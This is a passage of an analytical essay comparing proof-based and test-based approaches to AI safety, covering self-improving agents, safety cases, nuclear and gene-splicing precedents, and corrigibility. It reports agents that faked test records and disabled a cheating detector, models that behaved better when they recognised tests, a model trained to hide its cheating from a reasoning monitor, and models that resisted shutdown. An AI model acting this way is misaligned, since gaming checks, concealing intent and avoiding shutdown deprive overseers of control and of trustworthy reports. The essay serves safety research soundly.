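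The calculation also assumes that the agent's chance of passing a step in real use is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues emphasise that the tests don't check this. Suppose a hidden condition holds 10% of the time, and the agent passes every step when it holds and none when it doesn't. Tests of single steps will show a 10% success rate, which suggests a 1% chance of passing two steps in a row. The real chance is 10%, because whenever the agent passes the first step, it also passes the second.

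The hidden condition in that example is unrelated to testing, but an AI's behaviour may also depend on the tests themselves, because training has adapted the AI to them or because the AI recognises them.

### Changes that pass a proof and changes that pass a test

Two designs for self-improving AI show what happens when tests replace proofs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the change is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the information it has about its surroundings, and a *utility function*, which scores success as a number. It then searches for a proof that making a certain change now will give a higher expected utility than keeping its present code and continuing to search.

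If the axioms are true, making a change that passes this check is better than waiting for any alternative the program might find later. But the program must ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful. The theorem is also about usefulness rather than safety. Like any proof, it is only as good as its specification, which here is the utility function.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving a change will help is usually impossible in practice. For example, giving an AI coding agent another tool may help it or confuse it, depending on the language model and the task. Their system therefore tries each change and measures the result.

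The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it. The agent studies its own test results, then proposes and makes a change to that software, leaving the language model unchanged. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark. It keeps every version that still works and can edit code, including low-scoring ones, because a weak version may lead to a much better one later.

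Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions of the system that couldn't improve the agent making the changes, or that kept only the latest agent, did worse. Testing therefore found large improvements that a machine would have missed if it required proof before each change.

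The weakness of this approach is that the system improves whatever the test measures. Zhang and colleagues reported that some agents claimed to have run software tests when they hadn't, and wrote false records of the results. When the researchers asked the system to correct this kind of fault, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that their detector relied on, which stopped the detector from working.

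In the original experiments, the rules for choosing and keeping agents were fixed. Researchers have since given such systems more freedom. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions others that can also edit their own self-modification procedure. When a system can edit more of the process, it is more important to prevent it from changing how it is scored.

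### Recognising a test

A machine can also pass a test by behaving differently during the test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have produced more good results. Researchers noticed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions as they were driven.

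Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often contain unrealistic details and its training data includes descriptions of tests. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*. A model that recognises a test might behave well because it expects somebody to check its actions, or do something harmful because it believes the situation isn't real. Test results can therefore hide a problem or overstate it.

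Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied this problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They looked for *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to think about written rules against such behaviour before acting, then tested it in more than 180 settings that differed from those used in training.

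The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and for a smaller model, o4-mini, from 8.7% to 0.3%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers made a model more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

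Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 4% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 0.4%. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, its failure rate there would be 4%, ten times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.4% estimate more precise.

The fall from 13% to 0.4% after the training at Apollo Research and OpenAI could be mostly a real improvement, and the researchers deserve credit for looking for another explanation. But we can't tell from the size of the fall how much of it will carry over to ordinary use.

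### Repair or disguise?

As Wentworth warned about RLHF, training that lowers the measured rate of a fault may have repaired the model or only disguised the fault.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training can lead a model to disguise its cheating in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting and often stated there that it planned to cheat. A second language model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%.

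Baker and colleagues then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor found evidence of cheating in its reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the model stopped writing down its intention to cheat and still cheated at a significant rate. The monitor had detected cheating well, but it became much less useful once its output was used to train the model.

The researchers could tell that this wasn't a repair because they had another way to check for cheating. A developer with only the monitor would have seen the warnings disappear and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

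Disguised faults can also become more common when developers keep only the versions that pass a test. Suppose they train 100 versions of a faulty model. The training repairs the fault in 20, disguises it in five, and leaves it visible in 75. When the developers discard the 75 that fail the test, the share of versions with a disguised fault rises from 5% to 20%.

A repaired model and a disguised one will both pass the test used in training, so developers need a test that the two pass at different rates to tell them apart. Suppose a repaired model passes a new kind of test 95% of the time and a disguised one passes it 50% of the time. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely before, one pass raises the probability of a repair to about 66%, and ten independent passes raise it to 99.8%. But if all ten tests have the same weakness, such as an obviously artificial setting, they provide little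 more evidence than one.

One good source of such evidence is a detector that the developers never use for training or for choosing between versions. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they checked their repairs on benchmarks that the automated researchers had never seen. Developers have to use such a detector sparingly, because if they retrain the model every time it raises an alarm, they are in effect training against it.

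Developers can also change whether the model thinks it is in a test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did. If the fault stays rare when the model sees no sign of a test, it is more plausible that the fault was repaired. If the fault returns, the earlier result was at least partly due to the model recognising the test. With access to the model's internal calculations, researchers could try to suppress whatever makes it recognise a test. This would be useful only if they had identified the right part and suppressing it didn't damage the model in other ways.

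A third check is to compare the test results with records of ordinary use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release, which would also show whether people's prompts had changed. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it comes too late if the failure is unrecoverable.

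None of these checks is conclusive for a model that can recognise all of them. They are most useful while models are still weak enough to make mistakes when they hide something. For example, a model's written reasoning may reveal what it is hiding, as the OpenAI model's did before training discouraged this. Developers therefore have good reason not to train on that reasoning, even when it would make the next results look better.

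### Release as a training signal

Developers may also train a model against a measure without knowing it. When people use a language model, they publish some of its answers and discard the rest. Developers then train the next model on text from the internet, so it learns from the answers people chose to publish. GPT-3.5, for example, learned partly from web pages that people wrote with GPT-3's help.

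In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) imitated this process with a small language model and three kinds of planning puzzle. The model attempted 1,000 puzzles of each kind. A program checked the answers and kept only the correct ones, which the researchers used to train the next generation. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had almost tripled for two kinds and grown fivefold for the third. Later generations also found much longer solutions than the original model had.

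Corrêa and colleagues prove that this amounts to a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes an AI more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. In a simple version, each answer *y* changes the model by an amount proportional to

*r*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*)

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward, π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and ∇ log π(*y*) is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. If the reward is 1 for answers that people keep and 0 for those they discard, the discarded answers contribute nothing, and the change is the same as in ordinary training on the kept answers. People therefore set an unwritten reward when they choose what to publish.

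In the experiment, this reward was good because a program can check whether a plan solves a puzzle. People are less reliable judges, and if they publish answers that are persuasive but wrong, the next model will learn to be persuasive. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such an unstated reward could work against a model's safety training, and that a bias in what people select could accumulate over several generations. They didn't measure how strong these effects are in commercial models, whose developers filter the data and add a lot of further training.

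Publishing a safety test can make it less reliable. The next model may learn from the test and from published examples of answers that passed. It could then recognise the test or imitate a good answer, and so score higher than the old model, even if its behaviour elsewhere hasn't changed. To find out whether that behaviour has improved, the developer would need a test that had never been published.

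## Precautions and stepwise testing without a proof

A developer who has no proof, and whose test results may not carry over to ordinary use, can still limit the harm that the next failure could do. This is how people work when they take precautions without a proof. The method has five rules:

1. Start with strict limits.
2. Raise the exposure in small steps, for example by giving an AI one more tool or a few more users.
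3. Predict the result of each step before taking it.
4. Stop when a prediction fails.
5. Relax the limits only as experience builds up.

### Making errors bearable

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that regulators had done badly, but instead found a surprisingly sensible set of strategies, though no regulator had applied all of them well.

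According to Morone and Woodhouse, trial and error works best when errors do bearable harm and people get clear feedback soon. When these conditions don't hold, experts often try to work out every consequence in advance, which takes information that nobody has. Morone and Woodhouse recommend creating the missing conditions instead. If an error could be severe, people should first protect themselves against the worst result and then proceed by trial and error. If results arrive too slowly, they can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it needed enriched uranium for the atomic bomb.

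The first and last of the five rules come from this system. Regulators begin with cautious protections, then reduce their uncertainty through tests and experience, starting with the most serious dangers. They tighten the protections if the risk proves worse than they feared and loosen them if it proves milder.

Five technologies are a small sample, and Morone and Woodhouse accept that luck may explain part of the good record. Some of the learning was also very slow. People needed about 25 years to gather persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful. None of the five technologies could behave differently because somebody was testing it.

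### Wildavsky's objection to caution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) thought too much caution was itself dangerous. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. He argued that the steam engine would never have met this standard, and that technologies become safer because people learn from mistakes, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. In his view, preventing every imaginable danger also uses up resources needed when something unexpected happens.

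Wildavsky described a choice between anticipation, which prevents harm, and resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. He wanted a balance between the two. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but argues that resilience is usually better.

This is a good argument against requiring a proof for every new technology. It is weaker against the method of Morone and Woodhouse, which limits trials without forbidding them. But Wildavsky also objected to erring on the side of caution. He argued that a risk assessment already accounts for how bad each outcome would be, so adding extra caution counts the same danger twice.

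He is right if people must decide once and for all. If they can learn something first, caution may be worthwhile without any double counting. Suppose an experiment brings 20 units of benefit and has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Its expected value is 20 − 10 = 10. Now suppose a test would use up 2 units of value but reveal whether the experiment is dangerous. Testing first, and going ahead only if the result is good, has an expected value of 0.99 × 20 − 2 = 17.8.

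Resilience also requires that someone survives and is able to respond. In his version of resilience, Wildavsky would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous threats and rely on variety to cope with the rest. He added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. The same reasoning would favour limits on any single AI system that hospitals, banks and governments all came to depend on.

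### Chicago Pile-1

The rules about prediction got an unusually good test in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, at the University of Chicago. It was a stack of graphite blocks and uranium with no radiation shield or cooling system. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in the next generation per neutron in the current one. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so *k* rises with each added layer. Once *k* reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself.

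Uranium also emits a few neutrons without being struck. If *S* of these appear in each generation and *k* is below 1, the total settles at

*S* + *Sk* + *Sk*² + … = *S* ÷ (1 − *k*)

The count therefore grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, and 1 divided by the count approaches zero. The figures below are invented and give the count as a multiple of *S*.

| Layers | *k* | Neutron count | 1 ÷ count |
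|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 56 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.02 |

A physicist with only the counts for layers 40 and 50 could draw a straight line through the values in the last column and predict that they would reach zero at layer 60. The count at layer 56 would then test the prediction before anyone reached the threshold.

Fermi's team did much the same with a quantity that also allowed for the shape of the pile. The team kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in the pile during construction and took them out only to measure. The measurements indicated that the 57th layer would be enough, so the team stopped building there. The next day, 2 December, a physicist pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. Before each move, Fermi calculated where the neutron count should level off, and the team waited to see whether it did.

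The team knew from the predictions where the threshold was, but they intended to cross it. They could do so safely because some neutrons emerge seconds after the rest, as physicists had known since 1939. Most neutrons in such a pile produce the next generation within about a thousandth of a second, but about 0.65% are delayed. As long as *k* exceeds 1 by less than that percentage, the reaction can't grow quickly without the delayed neutrons. At the value of *k* reached that day, about 1.0006, the reaction took more than a minute to double, which left plenty of time to push the rods back in. If no neutrons had been delayed, it would have doubled roughly every second.

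A good warning is less useful without such a margin. At Los Alamos in August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium when his neutron counter showed that the next brick would be too much. He pulled it back, but it slipped from his hand onto the stack, and the burst of radiation killed him within a month.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had no instrument like a neutron counter to measure the danger when they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared they might create a new disease. In 1974, leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended resuming most of the work under containment that matched the estimated hazard.

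The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules, which Morone and Woodhouse describe as the closest thing to their complete system. The NIH banned six classes of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms. The most hazardous of the permitted experiments required air locks and other physical barriers. Scientists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a leak would probably do no harm.

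Researchers then tested separate parts of the risk. They fed volunteers up to ten billion bacteria of the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, to see whether escaped bacteria could establish themselves in people. All the bacteria died within days. The researchers also put the DNA of a virus into the strain and gave it to mice, to see whether gene splicing could make it dangerous. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus itself. Critics pointed out that this combination was a new route of infection. Most of the scientists involved found the results reassuring, and the NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1978. By spring 1982, it no longer prohibited any class of experiment.

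The NIH was funding the research that it regulated, and biologists had an interest in fewer rules, so their agreement alone is weak evidence. But the experiments gave everyone something more concrete to argue about. Nuclear regulators couldn't run similar experiments because they couldn't guarantee containment of an accident in a large reactor, and even several deliberate meltdowns would have covered only a few of the ways a reactor could fail. Morone and Woodhouse think this difference explains why the rules for reactors grew stricter while those for gene splicing grew looser.

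### What an AI developer can measure

AI developers have some of the same advantages. They can run a model on isolated computers, give it to a few users before the public, and withdraw it from their own service if something goes wrong. They can also predict some results of training. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text.

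But no theory predicts how accurately a model must predict text before it could escape human control. Benchmarks of hacking or independent work are more relevant, but nobody knows which score marks the threshold on those either. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a neutron count is the same whether or not anybody measures it. And developers have no well-tested reason, comparable to the delayed neutrons, to expect that an AI just past the threshold would gain power slowly enough for people to step in.

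Developers could still divide the danger into parts, as the biologists did. They might ask whether an AI could copy itself to an outside computer, whether it could keep running there, and what harm it could then do. They can run experiments on each question without a real escape. But the answers go out of date, because each new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, whereas the bacteria in later experiments were still K-12. Developers who relax a limit after good experience with one model therefore have reason to restore it for the next until they have repeated the tests.

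### Safety cases

Developers who use proofs, tests and precautions together need a way to show whether the combination is sufficient. Several British industries use a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. The developer describes the system and where it will run, lists unacceptable outcomes, and justifies any assumptions about the setting. The developer then divides the system into parts and argues that no part, alone or in combination with others, is likely to cause such an outcome. The aim is to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below some limit, such as 0.1%. The limit should be lower for worse catastrophes.

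Clymer and colleagues identify four kinds of argument:

- *Inability.* The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The evidence might be that it fails at simpler versions of the dangerous task after developers have trained it to succeed.
- *Control.* The AI could cause a catastrophe if nothing stood in its way, but the measures around it prevent this.
- *Trustworthiness.* The AI could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it reliably behaves as intended.
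- *Deference.* Other AIs, which have themselves earned trust, judge that it is safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. A proof about the software that confines an AI would support a control argument, and a clean test record might support an inability or trustworthiness argument.

Suppose the unacceptable outcome is that an AI copies itself out of the company's servers, and the limit on its probability is 0.1%. Tests indicate at most a 5% chance that the AI has the skill and would try, and a partly verified barrier has at most a 1% chance of failing. Multiplying the two gives at most 0.05%, which is under the limit. But this is correct only if the 1% applies to an AI skilled enough to attack the barrier. If the barrier's chance of failing against such an AI is 20%, the result is 1%, ten times the limit. Writing out the argument this way makes such a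 gap easier to find.

A developer who wants to release a product may not look very hard for gaps in its safety case. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. They describe 16 arguments a developer might use to show that a system is safe, but none is at once practical today, very strong and suitable for very powerful AI.

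### An argument from error rates

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, outlines in detail what a trustworthiness argument could look like. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. In training, two copies of the AI debate a question, a human judges the debate, and the winner receives a reward. The researchers hope that honest answers are the best way to win, because the opponent will expose false ones.

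The argument has four steps. Training has made the AI very good at the debate. An AI this good at the debate gives bad answers in at most a small fraction of cases. Further training during use keeps that fraction below a limit, ε, even as the questions change. In this setting, an AI with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last step depends on how much harm one error can do. Let ρ be the most that any single decision could cost, *k* the number of decisions that pass before retraining can correct the AI, and *T* the total number of decisions. If the training rewards exactly the right behaviour, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned AI grows no faster than

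ρ*k*√*T*

The average loss per decision is then proportional to ρ*k* ÷ √*T*, so it halves whenever the number of decisions quadruples. This is reassuring if ρ is small, such as a wasted afternoon. If a single decision could lose everything, the bound on the total loss is already at least that large after the first decision, and retraining can't help after such a loss.

The limit on the error rate has the same weakness. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, a million answers will include about 100 bad ones. A company could tolerate these if they were scattered among routine experiments, but a limit on the average doesn't prevent them from falling on the few questions that matter most. Buhl and colleagues therefore confine the AI to a setting where they think single errors would do little damage. The copy that runs experiments works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the company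 regularly resets. This limits what the AI can do directly, but a false report that the company's next model is safe could still do great harm if people believed it.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety case on this basis. For one thing, they don't know how to guarantee that an AI isn't avoiding some strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced.

### Releasing AI in steps

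OpenAI treats release as a way to learn, a policy it calls *iterative deployment*. In 2019, it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then published larger and larger versions over nine months. Its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* says that this much caution suited a world where AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. By then, OpenAI expected a continuous series of improving systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Gradual release is also meant to give society time to adapt.

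OpenAI earns money from releasing its models, but the argument is sound for failures that people notice and survive. Real users find faults that no tester thought of. How well the lessons apply to the next system depends on how similar it is to the last. A dangerous ability can appear quite suddenly in a series of releases that looks continuous to the public.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that an AI will have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone lets it make important ones. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience, and they warn that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile.

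If they are right that adoption will be slow, people will have many chances to notice and repair faults. But an AI's good behaviour in minor tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave in major ones if it can tell them apart. Slow adoption also offers little protection against an AI already at work inside the company that built it, as in the example of Buhl and colleagues. The company can give the AI access to its most important research without waiting for hospitals or banks to trust it.

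### Could partial safety make things worse?

Precautions might even increase the danger. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher, so she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

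The three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI. They assume that a serious failure, meaning one that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen. They also assume that the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the results to be, and that safety measures raise that expected level of power. On these assumptions, if we shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse, we shouldn't make AI safer.

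Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. The first is that failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety measures depend on fallible people, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous when AI is very powerful. The second reply is that failures could be made less harmful, for example by limiting what a failing AI can do. They expect the same obstacles there, but concede that some such measures could be a good idea, just as a falling climber could grab handles fixed to the rock. The third reply is that people might learn from the first failure. They answer that if safety measures make the outcome worse once, those measures will make it worse every later time too.

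This last answer is the least convincing, because a climber who has learned from a fall may be less likely to fall again. Looking only at the first failure also leaves out what happens after it. Let *d* be the harm from an early failure and *D* the harm from a much worse one later. Suppose that a safety measure prevents the early failure and leaves a probability *q* of the later one. Without the measure, the early failure happens, and the later one follows with probability *r*. The measure reduces the expected harm if

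*qD* < *d* + *rD*

When *D* is enormous, the conclusion depends on whether *q* is smaller than *r*. If an early disaster would persuade everyone to stop, *r* is close to zero and the philosophers' argument is strong. But if companies would patch the fault and carry on, *r* may be as high as *q* or higher, and preventing the early disaster saves lives without making the later one more likely.

The argument also doesn't apply to every precaution. A rule that stops developers from building a more capable model until they pass certain tests keeps the climber near the ground, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible response. But a filter that blocks a model's dangerous answers could work like the chalk if its developer took a year without incidents as a reason to build a far more powerful model behind the same filter.

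## What changes when safety is solved before capability

In the 2012 thread, the advocate of proof accepted trial and error only if people solve safety before capability. "Solved" could mean at least four things. People might have a theory of safe AI that holds at every level of capability. They might have safeguards known to work up to some level above today's. They might have an AI that lets them correct it, so they can repair their mistakes. Or they might live in a world that can contain any failure. Trial and error becomes more reasonable in all four cases, but different errors stay dangerous in each.

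### A theory for every level of capability

Taylor and colleagues (2016) want solutions to AI safety problems to still apply to systems much more capable than today's. They regard a solution as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the AI not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. A secret password that keeps an AI off the internet fails this standard because it stops working once the AI finds it. A theory that met the standard would have to explain why the AI wouldn't use the password even if it knew it.

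With such a theory, developers could use trial and error for almost everything else. They could experiment to find out whether an AI is fast, useful or good at chemistry, because these experiments would not risk an unrecoverable failure. Fermi's team had this advantage on a small scale. They knew about delayed neutrons, so they could cross the threshold and adjust the reactor while it ran.

The dangerous errors would be in the theory or in the program that implements it. Castle Bravo's designers had a good theory, but they overlooked a reaction that made the explosion far larger than they expected. Somebody would have to check the theory before relying on it at untested levels of capability, so this meaning of "solved" comes close to the original demand for proof.

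### Safeguards that work up to a known level

Developers without such a theory may still know that their safeguards work up to a certain level. The levels below it are their safe range. The following model is only an illustration and uses an invented scale of capability. A step is acceptable if

present capability + step size + measurement error < top of the safe range

Suppose the best AI has a capability of 80 points, the next version will add 10, measurements may be wrong by 5, and the safeguards work up to 100. Then 80 + 10 + 5 = 95, so the developers may take the step. From 90, the same step could reach 105, which is above the safeguards' limit, so the developers must extend the safe range, measure more accurately or take a step of less than 5 points.

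The measurement error allows for an AI that is more capable than its scores suggest, perhaps because it holds back in tests or users later find better ways to use it. The step size must be the largest plausible jump in capability, not the planned one. If training that usually adds 10 points could add 16, then a score of 80 plus 16 plus a measurement error of 5 gives 101, and the step is too risky.

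Developers can safely make mistakes with an AI inside the safe range, but only if the numbers in the inequality are right. The top of the range is the hardest to establish, because they have no AI at 100 to test. They could test the safeguards against a weaker AI with access to the safeguards' source code, unlimited attempts and help from human experts. But the results apply to an AI at 100 only if those advantages make up for the weaker AI's lack of ability.

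A margin can also disappear quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. Suppose the safeguards work for AIs that can handle 16-hour tasks, and the best AI can handle 8-hour ones. This margin of one doubling lasts four months, and may already be gone if the measurement is wrong by a factor of two. A margin of three doublings lasts a year if safety research stands still. If research extends the safeguards' range by one doubling every six months, capability gains three doublings a year and the range gains two, so the margin lasts three years.

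Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and any single scale is a simplification. Suppose safeguards work on AIs that score up to 100 in hacking and up to 100 in persuasion. An AI that scores 70 in hacking and 110 in persuasion is outside that range, even though its average of 90 looks safe. An AI that scores 95 in both could still be dangerous if it can persuade an employee to open a system that it can't hack. Developers therefore need to check each dangerous ability and how the abilities combine.

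### A theorem that depends on trying weaker AIs first

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes an AI by a list of its capabilities instead of a single number. He proposes giving the AI the main goal of being switched off, with useful work as its second choice. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, had made a similar proposal, in which the AI's attempts to shut itself down would alert people to dangerous capabilities.

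In Conitzer's design, the AI runs inside two sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, one within the other. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and just outside it is a button that switches the AI off. If the AI can't get out of the inner sandbox, its best option is to help people. Any worrying ability should give the AI a quick way to reach the button. For example, if developers worry that the AI might gain free access to the web, they can set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits.

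Conitzer then states a theorem, which he calls informal. It makes four assumptions about every dangerous set of capabilities *c*:

1. There is a lower set *a* that is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and so is anything above it.
2. Developers will try an AI with capabilities *b*, between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately escape the inner sandbox and press the button.
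4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

The conclusion is that nobody will ever build an AI with capabilities *c*. Before building one, a developer would try an AI with capabilities *b*. That AI would escape and switch itself off, and the developer would stop there.

The proof takes only three lines, but the difficulty is in its assumptions, which Conitzer himself describes as rather strong. Developers must foresee every dangerous ability when they build the inner sandbox. The AI must actually pursue the goal they gave it. Capability must not jump from below *a* to *c* in one step, which the safe-range model also requires. The fourth assumption is about people, so engineering can't make it true. The theorem is still useful because it applies a formal argument to a process of trial and error, showing that developers can combine the two methods and what they would have to guarantee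 about their own behaviour.

### An AI that lets people correct it

Developers could also aim for an AI that helps them repair whatever they got wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define this property, which is called correctability here. A correctable AI

- tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or switch it off;
- doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers;
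- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage;
- preserves people's ability to correct it, including when it changes itself or builds other AIs.

Soares and colleagues argue that most goals give an AI a reason to resist correction, because it can usually achieve a goal better if it keeps running and keeps that goal. They study the simple case of an AI with an off button. The obvious solution is to reward the AI for shutting down when somebody presses it, but the reward is hard to set.

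Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 units to the AI, and people will press the button with probability one half. For 1 unit of effort, the AI can make sure that nobody presses it, or that somebody does. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
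| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

If the AI gets no reward for being switched off, it protects itself. If the reward is 20, it tries to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening people. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 8 and 12, and this interval shrinks as manipulation becomes easier. A reward of exactly 10 makes the AI indifferent to the button, but then it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

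Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such arguments show how a real AI would behave in a catastrophe, because an AI may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and a catastrophe would interfere with many of them. He also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing these models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for OpenAI's o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction had priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

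As Thorstad points out, no model in the experiment could do significant harm. The results are therefore good evidence that people can correct this fault in models like these, but weak evidence that they could correct it in a more capable AI when more is at stake.

### Does correctability improve itself?

Paul Christiano argues in a post also titled *Corrigibility* (2017) that correctability doesn't have to be perfect from the start. If it did, it would be no easier to achieve by trial and error than any other kind of safety. He imagines an AI that acts on what its overseer wants in the short term, including the ability to switch it off. The AI may misunderstand some of the overseer's wishes, but even a rough understanding is enough to recognise that the overseer would like the misunderstandings corrected. The AI therefore helps to correct them and builds successors that are easier to correct.

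Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction". Developers only have to get the AI into the basin, where small errors are corrected, rather than prevent every error. He contrasts this with an AI that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals. In that case, a slight difference in goals could make the AI and its overseer adversaries.

An example with invented numbers shows when repairs can make an imperfectly correctable AI more correctable. Suppose we measure an AI's distance from full correctability in points, and it stops cooperating with repairs above 10. Each new version adds 2 points of error, and then people and the AI together remove half the total. An AI that starts at 8 goes to 5, then 3.5, and settles near 2.

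Now suppose that a quarter of each version's new error, or half a point, never appears in any test. The visible error stays at its starting level of 1.5 points, while the hidden error grows by half a point per version. After 17 versions the total reaches 10 points, although the test results have looked equally good throughout.

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, makes this kind of objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compares the developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon fix every leak that appears on the lake, and after that more tests there won't help. They will need a theory of waves, salt and rust to know how strong each part must be. The wear and the storm correspond to what happens to an AI as it runs many research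 projects, improves itself and thinks hard about its own goals. A correctable AI would gladly report a flaw, but Gillen expects it would often be guessing about its future behaviour, as its developers are. When a commenter suggested that the AI might notice and report changes in its behaviour as they begin, he agreed that this could sometimes happen.

Christiano acknowledges part of the problem, accepting that an AI which has learned to be correctable may fail in unfamiliar conditions. He proposes training it on deliberately difficult cases. He also thought existing methods were reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably", a qualification that is crucial for someone deciding whether to take an unrecoverable risk.

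### Starting from an AI that is almost correctable

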